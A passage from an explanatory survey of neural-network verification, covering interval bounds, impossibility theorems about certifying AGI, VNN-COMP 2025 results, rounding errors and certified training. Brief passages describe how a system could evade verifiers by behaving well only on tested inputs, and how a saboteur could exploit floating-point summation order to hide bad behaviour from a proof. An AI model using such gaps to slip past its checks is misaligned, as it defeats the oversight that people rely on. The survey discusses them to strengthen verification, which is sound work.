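Interval propagation never splits, so it takes little more computation than running the network. But its bounds may be loose, and how loose depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that compute the same function. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval propagation bounds the output of one network by 1.5 and the other by 1, which is the true maximum.

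One of their building blocks, a unit that clips every value above 1 to 1, also lets interval propagation prove the specification in the worked example. Adding it gives a new output z = 1 − ReLU(1 − y). Since y never exceeds 1 for any permitted input, z equals y and the network still computes the same function. Interval propagation still puts y between 0 and 2, so 1 − y lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(1 − y) lies between 0 and 1, and so does z. This proves z ≤ 1.5 without any splitting. The clip would keep the output at or below 1 even if y could exceed 1, so it enforces the property as well as making it easier to prove.

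The main theorem of Baader and colleagues is that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. They prove this by cutting the function by height into thin slices and building each slice from small bumps. Clipping units keep the output for each slice within that slice, and only four slices can loosen the bounds.

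The same three researchers later proved that the tolerance cannot be zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place three points on a line, labelled negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. The function 1 − |x| classifies them with the widest possible margin, because its sign changes halfway between neighbouring points, at −1 and 1. This function can be written as 1 − h₁ − h₂, using the two units of the worked example. For inputs between −a and a, interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2a, which is positive only if a is below ½, although the true output is positive for every a below 1.

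Other ReLU networks can do better on these points, but Mirman and colleagues prove that interval propagation cannot certify the full margin for any ReLU network, whatever its shape. A network with the full margin must output zero at both −1 and 1. Whenever two inputs share an output, interval propagation gives bounds that include the shared value for some range strictly between them. Some range between −1 and 1 therefore has interval bounds that include zero, although the true outputs there are all positive.

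The two theorems are compatible because only one allows an error. With a tolerance of 0.01, some network approximates 1 − |x| closely enough for intervals to certify the middle point for every a below 0.99. However, such networks need depth. Mirman and colleagues show that with a single hidden layer, intervals cannot certify half the full margin for nine or more points with alternating labels.

They offer these limits to explain why certified image classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones, but the explanation is weaker than it looks. The three-point theorem concerns certification up to the halfway point between examples with different labels, and image benchmarks usually use much smaller margins. The single-layer theorem covers smaller margins, but image classifiers have many layers.

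The limits also come from the proof method rather than from networks themselves. A verifier that splits the input range at zero proves the full margin of 1 − |x| immediately. Changing the activation function also works. If a unit computes |x| directly, interval propagation bounds its output between 0 and a, which gives the exact lower bound of 1 − a for 1 − |x|. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not extend to such units, but in their preliminary experiments these units made networks no easier to train or verify.

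Methods tighter than intervals keep some of the dependence between units. One common method, a convex relaxation, encloses the bent graph of each undecided ReLU in a triangle. In the worked example, the upper edges of the triangles give h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

This does not always work when a function has several inputs. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that tighter relaxations can handle more functions of one variable precisely. But even the tightest relaxation that treats units one at a time cannot precisely handle the class of convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions of several variables, whatever ReLU network expresses them. The maximum of two numbers belongs to this class, and Bollig's small network for it gives an example of a loose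 bound. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle method bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the maximum never exceeds 1.

The existence theorem is encouraging for training for verifiability. It shows that for any continuous task and any nonzero error tolerance, there is a ReLU network that meets the tolerance and that interval analysis can certify. Computing with vectors of floating-point numbers therefore does not in itself rule out proof. But the theorem gives no practical way to find such a network, because its construction lays a grid over the inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a grid with ten steps per pixel would have about 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

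Wang and colleagues prove, under the same standard assumption as before, that no efficient method can convert every network into one with tight interval bounds. If such a method existed, a single pass of interval propagation through the converted network would reveal the original network's range of outputs, which is hard to compute. The conversion remains hard even if the original network is already robust. This is a reason to build in verifiability during training instead of adding it to a finished network, since a training method only has to find some certifiable network that does the job, not reproduce an existing one. Whether gradient descent can find such networks at a reasonable size is an empirical question.

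### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a stronger barrier than NP-completeness because it rules out even very slow algorithms. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as never giving a negative answer, but not features of its text, such as its length.

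*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that an algorithm could decide some property, that a program Q has the property, and that a program which never answers anything lacks it. (In the opposite case, the argument works with the roles reversed.) For any program M and input w, someone can write a new program that runs M on w and, if M halts, then behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

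The proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that can run other programs for an unlimited time. A feed-forward network stops after a fixed number of steps, so it can't implement the new program that the proof constructs. Bollig's decision algorithm therefore doesn't contradict Rice's theorem. Even for ordinary code, the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct, as people did for seL4.

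Replacing a feed-forward network with general-purpose code makes Rice's theorem more of an obstacle, although the change may still be worthwhile if the code is built under restrictions. The theorem applies more readily to the system around a network than to the network itself. An agent that could write and run code with unlimited time and memory would be a general-purpose program, whether it stored its knowledge in float vectors or in labelled rules.

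### Impossibility claims about general AI

Two recent papers use arguments of this kind against safe general AI. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that either answer a question or abstain. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe. A system counts as AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time.

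Panigrahy and Sharan's central example is a program built to contradict a system, A. The program runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If A is safe, it cannot answer that the program halts, because that answer would be false. The program therefore halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program halts, but A can never give the correct answer. They extend the result to planning, to finding paths in networks of points, to systems that use randomness, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

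The proof is sound but depends on demanding definitions. A system doesn't count as AGI if it misses a single problem of this contrived kind. The system could still state that if A is safe, the program halts, which is most of what the human proves. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, may allow all three properties together.

The theorem also limits what a safe system can answer, not what people can prove about the system. A collision-avoidance network takes a few sensor readings and cannot receive a program as input, so it is not AGI under this definition and does not need to be. It is easy to prove that even a system that always abstains is safe in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

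Gumbau Mezquita's single-author preprint makes the broader claim that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. He defines an alignment property as any set of computable functions, and a universal verifier must decide for every program whether its function belongs to the set. An AGI must be able to compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and to modify itself without restriction. Under these definitions, the basic result restates Rice's theorem.

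Gumbau Mezquita anticipates the objection that real machines are finite, and concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether a fixed finite system is safe. He argues, however, that a guarantee for AGI must hold across all possible finite configurations. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a component in an aircraft runs on one known configuration. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. The PSPACE result concerns specifications in a logic that allows unrestricted recursion. Checking linear conditions on a ReLU network is no harder than the search for violations that Sälzer and Lange analysed.

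The paper's most distinctive theorem is about self-modification, where a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be lastingly certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

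That conclusion does not follow. Let "safe" mean answering every whole number with a number from 0 to 99. Suppose that if the current program answers 0 with 0, the rule produces a program that adds the input to the current program's answer and keeps the last two digits. Otherwise, the rule produces a program that always answers 500. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, and the theorem applies to it. But if the starting program returns the last two digits of its input, every later version answers 0 with 0, so the rule never produces the program that answers 500. All versions are provably safe, although each computes a different function from the one before. A property can therefore be undecidable over all programs but provable for one starting program and its successors, which is what a designer would need. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that limiting the permitted modifications can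 avoid the theorem, though it somewhat reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

He also proves that a system can evade any verifier that checks its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights. In the worked example, splitting at zero covers infinitely many values of x with two short calculations.

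Neither paper's definitions specify how a system stores what it has learned, so where their theorems apply, a system made of decision trees, logic circuits or readable code would face the same limits as one made of float vectors.

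## What verification tools achieve on ordinary trained networks

Worst-case theorems don't show how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. Researchers measure this by running verifiers on shared sets of networks and specifications under a time limit. α,β-CROWN has the best record, having won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It bounds each undecided unit between two straight lines, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem into cases only if that is not enough.

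### How the leading verifier works

Bollig's small network for computing the larger of two numbers illustrates all three steps. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₂ is never negative, so two of the three hidden units are decided and the output is ReLU(z) + x₂, where z = x₁ − x₂. The remaining unit is undecided because z can take any value from −1 to 1.

The verifier first replaces the undecided unit with two lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

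αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The verifier then works backwards from the output, substituting a line for each undecided unit, until it has bounds on the output that are linear functions of the inputs. This backward pass is the method known as CROWN. It is tighter than interval propagation because it remembers which inputs each quantity depends on. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the example of adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂ when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. CROWN finds that the sum is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2, while interval propagation allows anything from −4 to 4.

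The verifier then chooses the slopes. Suppose it must prove that the output never falls below x₁. The lower line shows that the output minus x₁ is at least (α − 1)z. With α = 1 this is zero and the proof succeeds, but with α = 0 it can be as low as −1. If the specification is instead that the output never falls below x₂, the bound is αz, and the proof needs α = 0. No fixed slope suits both properties, so the verifier adjusts the slope of every undecided unit by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so any proof the verifier finds is valid, though a poor search may miss one.

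Some properties can't be proved with any choice of slopes. The upper line's slope is fixed, so in the example the upper bound stays at 1.5, the loose value the triangle method gives. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, the verifier has to branch on the sign of z. The output is x₁ in one branch and x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 1.

Within a branch, the verifier may also need to use the sign of z, which is fixed there. In the branch where z is not positive, the output is x₂. Over all pairs of inputs, including those that belong to the other branch, the difference x₂ − x₁ ranges from −1 to 1. But in this branch, adding βz for any β of zero or more can only lower the difference, so x₂ − x₁ + βz is a valid lower bound, and with β = 1 it is exactly zero. The tool optimises these multipliers, the β in its name, together with the slopes. It therefore doesn't have to solve a separate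 optimisation problem exactly for every branch, and a graphics processor can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of branches in one pass.

Other techniques reduce the number of branches. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, uses a technique from the solvers that chip designers rely on. When it finds an impossible combination of on and off units, it records the combination and discards every later branch that contains it. In the worst case the number of branches still grows exponentially, and a problem counts as solved only if the tool finishes within the time limit.

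### The 2025 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The 16 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, which left 20 seconds per instance for sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for the larger image classifiers. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with at most one graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time scored zero.

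α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95 per cent. NeuralSAT solved 90 per cent and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, 78 per cent. These totals flatter the tools a little, because 1,080 of the instances concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share is 92 per cent. "Solved" also doesn't mean "proved safe". The winner produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, so a large share of the specifications were false.

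The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks. The power-grid, vision-transformer and VGG-16 benchmarks come from the extended track.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
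| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Image classification, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classification, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
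| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. When researchers first published these specifications, verification took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance. The unsolved instances in the table are those that a single rented machine could not settle in a short time, so an engineer with more time or hardware could probably settle some of them.

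The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances. Some of those instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units decided, but others allow changes to the whole image. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but 75 of their 200 instances remained unsolved. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simpler method could already verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes them too, so the unsolved share in both benchmarks overstates the difficulty of a typical image.

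The difficulty of verifying a network can depend as much on how it computes a function as on the function itself. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided units. On a benchmark that included networks rewritten this way, α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the instances, and no other tool solved more than 35 per cent.

Another benchmark uses the kind of network for which verification is NP-complete. Each of its 100 instances encodes a random 3SAT puzzle with up to 100 variables in a network with a single hidden layer, and the answers were known in advance. Three tools got every instance right. Random puzzles of this size are far from the hardest possible, but the result shows that a tool can do well on a class of problems that probably has no fast general solution.

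The competition is limited evidence about ordinary networks for two reasons. First, many of the networks, including the sentence classifiers, the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, had been trained to be more robust or easier to verify. Second, the winning team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the selection partly reflects what its method can handle. Its lead is still valid, since it also came first or tied for first on most of the benchmarks that others proposed.

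### What the proofs cover

Most of the proofs for large networks concern local robustness, and the regions they cover can be tiny. The camera benchmark covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A proof shows that the classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves that far, but a robot crossing a room moves much farther. Covering one metre of straight-line movement would take about 50,000 such regions, since each extends only a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction.

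Some specifications have a clearer practical meaning and come closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. The power-grid networks predict generator settings, and their specifications limit how far the predictions may violate physical and operating constraints, such as the capacity of a transmission line. Aerospace engineers contributed a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, along with rules of the form "if the sensor readings are in these ranges, the estimate must be in that range". The controller certificates must hold over a whole bounded set of states, not just near one example. But these networks are small. The largest has 680,000 parameters, and those whose specifications cover a whole operating range have only a few inputs.

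The sentence classifiers are the examples most relevant to chatbot safety. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. To write a specification, the designers generated variations of a sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box that contains all of their lists. A proof shows that the network gives the right answer at every point in the box.

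A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where that guarantee doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Conversely, a counterexample may be a point in the box that no sentence produces. The 647 refuted specifications therefore show that the network does not meet the specification as written, which only approximates what its designers wanted. They don't show that 647 sentences have dangerous paraphrases.

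### Wrong answers

Software that implements a sound method can still contain bugs. Kaulen and colleagues usually had no independent record of the right answers, so they relied on disagreements between tools to find errors. If one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, they ran the network on the counterexample to check whether it violated the specification. This procedure cannot catch a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample.

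A new problem arose in 2025 when some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. For the first, they accepted only counterexamples that violated the specification on their own machine. For the second, they also accepted those that came within one millionth of violating it.

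| Tool | Answers counted as wrong, strict rule | Answers counted as wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors. It searches for violations by sampling and reports that a property holds if it finds none, and its author describes such reports as unsound. The error counts for the other tools may be too high, because a counterexample that passes only with the tolerance may not violate the specification. PyRAT's two "wrong" proofs, for example, may be correct under the strict reading.

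Twelve of NeuralSAT's errors and 18 of CORA's are harder to excuse because they probably indicate bugs. In each case, the tool reported that a property holds on an instance from SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid a counterexample in every instance. The strict rule counted these reports as correct. α,β-CROWN found all 50 hidden counterexamples, but its own team designed the benchmark.

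On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the strict rule but last with the tolerance. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19. NNV's developers say they included a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the difference.

These disagreements would matter less if verifiers had to supply proofs that a small, separate program could check. Kaulen and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. At present, a user who reads "proved" has to trust the whole verifier, including its GPU code. Omohundro's scheme, in which people need to trust only a simple checker, depends on such proofs, but the competition does not yet require them.

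### Larger networks and transformers

Limited memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* tests two ways of splitting them across two processors, both borrowed from the training of large models.

In tensor parallelism, each processor stores part of every matrix and does part of the calculation. The test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, or about 1.1 billion weights. Sharing the work cut each processor's peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This network is larger than any in the competition, but the test measured memory and did not prove any useful property of it. For deeper networks, the method falls back on interval propagation inside the shared parts, which loosens the bounds. The resulting bounds differed from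 the single-processor bounds by 2 to 6 in networks with two shared parts, and by more than 700 in a network with three. They remained sound but would be too loose to prove much.

The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. The processors assemble each layer's complete weight matrix just before they need it and discard it afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one processor. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. With this method, the tool also completed a proof for one of the larger CIFAR-100 classifiers from the 2024 competition.

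The savings from dividing only the storage have a limit. For a network with d layers of h units each, a rough formula puts the peak memory on each of P processors at

h²(d/P + 1 + C)

where C is the number of bound matrices in use at once. Adding processors shrinks only the first term, because every processor still has to hold one full weight matrix and all the bound matrices. During branching, the largest item in memory turned out to be the adjustable slopes, which neither method divides. More memory also does nothing to reduce the number of branches. Spreading the work over processors lets a tool attempt larger networks, but it does not remove the exponential growth that stops the tool on difficult ones.

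Transformers pose a different difficulty because their attention layers, which relate the words of a sentence to one another, multiply uncertain activations by each other, whereas the layers of a ReLU network multiply them by fixed weights. The graph of a product qk of two activations is a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier has to enclose between planes.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve on an earlier method that uses one fixed plane on each side. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the earlier method bounds qk from above by q. This is poor when q = 1 and k = 0.2, since it gives 1 when the product is 0.2. Swapping the roles of q and k gives another valid bound, k, which is exact at that point but poor when q is small and k is large. The product never exceeds the smaller of the two, and the smaller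 of q and k can be written as q − ReLU(q − k). A verifier can then apply the adjustable lower line from ordinary ReLU networks, which gives

qk ≤ q − α(q − k)

for any α from 0 to 1. Setting α to 0 gives back the old plane, setting it to 1 gives the new one, and an optimiser can choose any mixture that suits the property.

Liu and colleagues tested this method on ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact version of Google's BERT language model, with 140 verification tasks for each model. They report clearly tighter bounds on most of the 1,400 tasks, with acceptable running times. A successful proof shows that the model's verdict on one sentence stays the same when the lists of numbers representing chosen words change by less than a given distance. It covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's numbers fall within that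 distance.

Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at a very early stage. Their models classify text, whereas a chatbot writes an answer by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, feeding each one back in as input. A guarantee about a whole answer would have to cover every step. It would also need a specification of a good answer, which is much harder to write than a specification that the classification does not change.

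The tools are far from handling frontier models by every measure. VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many. Parameter counts probably understate the gap, since the small vision transformers were harder to verify than VGG-16. Nothing the tools have achieved so far contradicts Yudkowsky's doubts about verifying such models after the fact. They now routinely settle questions about small networks with a few inputs and a precisely defined task, which he did not claim was out of reach.

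### Whether rounding is the obstacle

Floating-point arithmetic complicates proof because computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of almost every operation, while most verification methods assume exact arithmetic. According to MIRI's transcript of the 2021 exchange, Omohundro said that interval computation still gives guaranteed bounds, typically with an overhead of "just a factor of 2".

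The factor of two is plausible for a single pass through a network. An interval has a centre c and a radius r. A layer with weights W and bias b maps the centre to Wc + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed, so the calculation needs two multiplications where the network needs one. Rounding the ends of each interval outwards can also account for the computer's rounding errors. The intervals usually stay narrow if the input is a single point. Doubling the computation does not give a useful bound over a wide range of inputs, where verification requires optimisation and branching, which take far more computation.

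Ignoring rounding can invalidate a proof. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Calculating (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and compilers add long lists of numbers in different orders. A saboteur could exploit this to build a network that behaves well when numbers are added in the order the verifier assumes, but badly when they are added in the order the deployed hardware uses.

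*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which Jia and Rinard exploited numerical error to refute claims of robustness. It also cites Szász and colleagues, who argue that a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic may not be sound for the deployed network. Baader and colleagues proved that some network with tight interval bounds exists for every continuous task, but their theorem has the same limitation because it assumes exact arithmetic. According to *TorchLean*, Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that robust approximation results for floating-point networks need an explicit model of limited precision.

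Rounding errors seem to be small when nobody is deliberately exploiting them. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a self-published online book, compares proved and measured rounding errors for a network that recognises handwritten digits with 97.8 per cent accuracy. The measured error in the network's output scores was 0.000016, and in 29.5 million measurements, rounding never switched a ReLU unit on or off. However, the book's theorem guarantees only that the error in the scores is at most 5,100, which is useless in practice.

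The theorem is so loose because it assumes that every weight and activation is at its limit and that every error pushes in the same direction. An interval calculation on the network's actual numbers, of the kind Omohundro recommended, should give a much tighter bound for a given input. Engineers can then leave a margin for rounding error. If the specification requires an output below 1.5 and the verifier proves that it stays below 1.4 in exact arithmetic, a rounding error of up to 0.1 will not violate the specification. But they have to prove that the error is within the margin, because measurements on ordinary inputs would not reveal a hidden switch.

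### Giving the network and the proof one meaning

Rounding is only one of the ways a correct proof can end up describing a different network from the one that runs. Developers usually write a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to a standard file format and give that file to the verifier. George and colleagues point out that the export may record only the operations from one run and miss the program's other paths. The original and exported versions may also treat the edges of an image differently, or ignore different words in an attention layer.

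TorchLean addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A developer writes the network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph in which every operation has an exact mathematical definition. The same graph can be interpreted using real numbers for a proof, 32-bit numbers for running the network, or intervals or linear bounds for verification. Outside tools such as α,β-CROWN can search for the bounds, but Lean checks their results against the graph, so a bug in the search cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

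For fast execution, the design still depends on code for NVIDIA's graphics processors that Lean does not verify. George and colleagues explicitly mark this boundary so that users know what they still have to trust. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* takes a similar approach to training. Its software generates the code for the graphics processor from the same data structure that the proofs use, but users still have to trust the code generator, the compiler and the hardware. To check those parts, the project compared its results with those of a separate system. For a simple network the two agreed to about two parts in ten million after one training step, but for a more complex one only to about one part in ten thousand, because the compilers added numbers in different orders.

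Yudkowsky replied to Omohundro that floating-point error was never what would kill anyone, and the evidence mostly supports him. Engineers know how to bound rounding errors, and doing so takes little computation compared with the branching that limits today's verifiers. But the evidence also weakens the link he drew between floating-point vectors and the difficulty of proof, because a version of VGG-16 with exact arithmetic would have just as many undecided units, and a transformer with exact arithmetic would still multiply one uncertain quantity by another.

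His remark understates the problem in one respect, though. He was worried about a system that might work against its designers. Such a system, or a person tampering with it, would have reason to look for any difference between the proof and the machine, and rounding creates one. A proof meant to constrain an adversary therefore has to account for the real hardware's arithmetic, even if the theorem is about something else.

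## Experiments in training networks to be easier to verify

Baader and colleagues proved that certifiable networks exist. To test whether gradient descent can find them, researchers have changed either the training loss or the design of the layers. Most experiments use image classifiers, and most guarantees concern local robustness.

### Training on a worst-case bound

Ordinary training runs the network on an example and calculates a loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer. Certified training allows the example to change by up to a set amount. It uses interval propagation to bound the worst output that any such change could cause, and calculates the loss on that bound. The bound is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can lower this loss too.

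Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute ReLU(x), and its score is y = a·h₁ − b·h₂. A higher score means more confidence in the right label, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸ). The training example is x = 1, and x may change by up to 0.1. The network computes y = x for every positive x whether a = 3 and b = 2 or a = 1 and b = 0, so the ordinary loss is 0.313 either way.

Interval propagation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives a lower bound of 0.9a − 1.1b. The bound is 0.5 for the first pair of weights and 0.9 for the second, where it equals the true minimum. The certified loss is 0.474 for the first pair and 0.341 for the second, so training favours the weights for which the bound is exact.

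Adversarial training, a more common way to make networks robust, does not have this effect. It searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most and calculates the loss on the changed example. Here the worst input is 0.9, where the loss is 0.341 for both pairs of weights. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network that resists strong attacks but is still extremely hard to verify.

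The certified loss penalises all cancellation between units, including cancellation that a task needs. Bollig's small network that computes the larger of two numbers relies on such cancellation. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, interval propagation can only show that the network's output is at most 2, although the true maximum is 1. Penalising useful cancellation is probably one reason certified training lowers accuracy.

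Tighter bounds ought to reduce the problem, but in practice the loosest ones have trained the best networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the interval loss being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes it easier for gradient descent to follow. Recent methods keep the intervals but give them little weight. A typical loss is

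(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on one task. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. After training, researchers use a branching verifier such as α,β-CROWN to find proofs that intervals alone would miss.

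### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which it is proved to be locally robust. The table gives both for three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), TinyImageNet (200 classes), and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels (1,000 classes). A permitted change of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

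| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with adversarial training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues and the last from De Palma. Both methods use a second network of the same architecture as a teacher, trained only by adversarial training. The certified network learns to imitate the teacher, while the interval loss keeps it verifiable. The last column gives the teacher's accuracy. Comparing the certified network with its teacher understates the full loss of accuracy, because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 for years, though with better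 architectures than these seven-layer networks.

In return, the networks become easier to verify. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images of each dataset. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, it certified 1.2 per cent of the images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent for the student. On TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4 per cent for the teacher and 32.6 per cent for the student. It certified none for the other two teachers.

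The teachers are themselves fairly robust. At 2/255, the teacher that Melis and colleagues trained withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and its student did so on 68.4 per cent. The student's certified accuracy was 65.1 per cent, so the verifier could prove robustness on nearly all of the images where the student withstood the attacks. Certified training makes networks much easier to prove robust than adversarial training does, but it doesn't make them more robust.

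Newer training methods improve on the original interval method mainly for small changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, the original method reaches a certified accuracy of 56.0 per cent at 2/255, nine points below the newest method, but at 8/255 it is only half a point behind. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled. They searched systematically for good settings for each method and found that earlier researchers had tuned the older methods poorly.

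The method of Melis and colleagues averages 0.37 points higher certified accuracy than the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This lead is too small to show that the method is better, because better tuning alone raised both the standard and certified accuracy of one existing method by about two points on TinyImageNet.

Kaulen and colleagues also note that researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results were always worse. Published accuracies, possibly including those in the table, are therefore somewhat too high. Verification also still takes a lot of computing time. Verifying one method's networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut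 this to 208 hours without changing the best trade-offs.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

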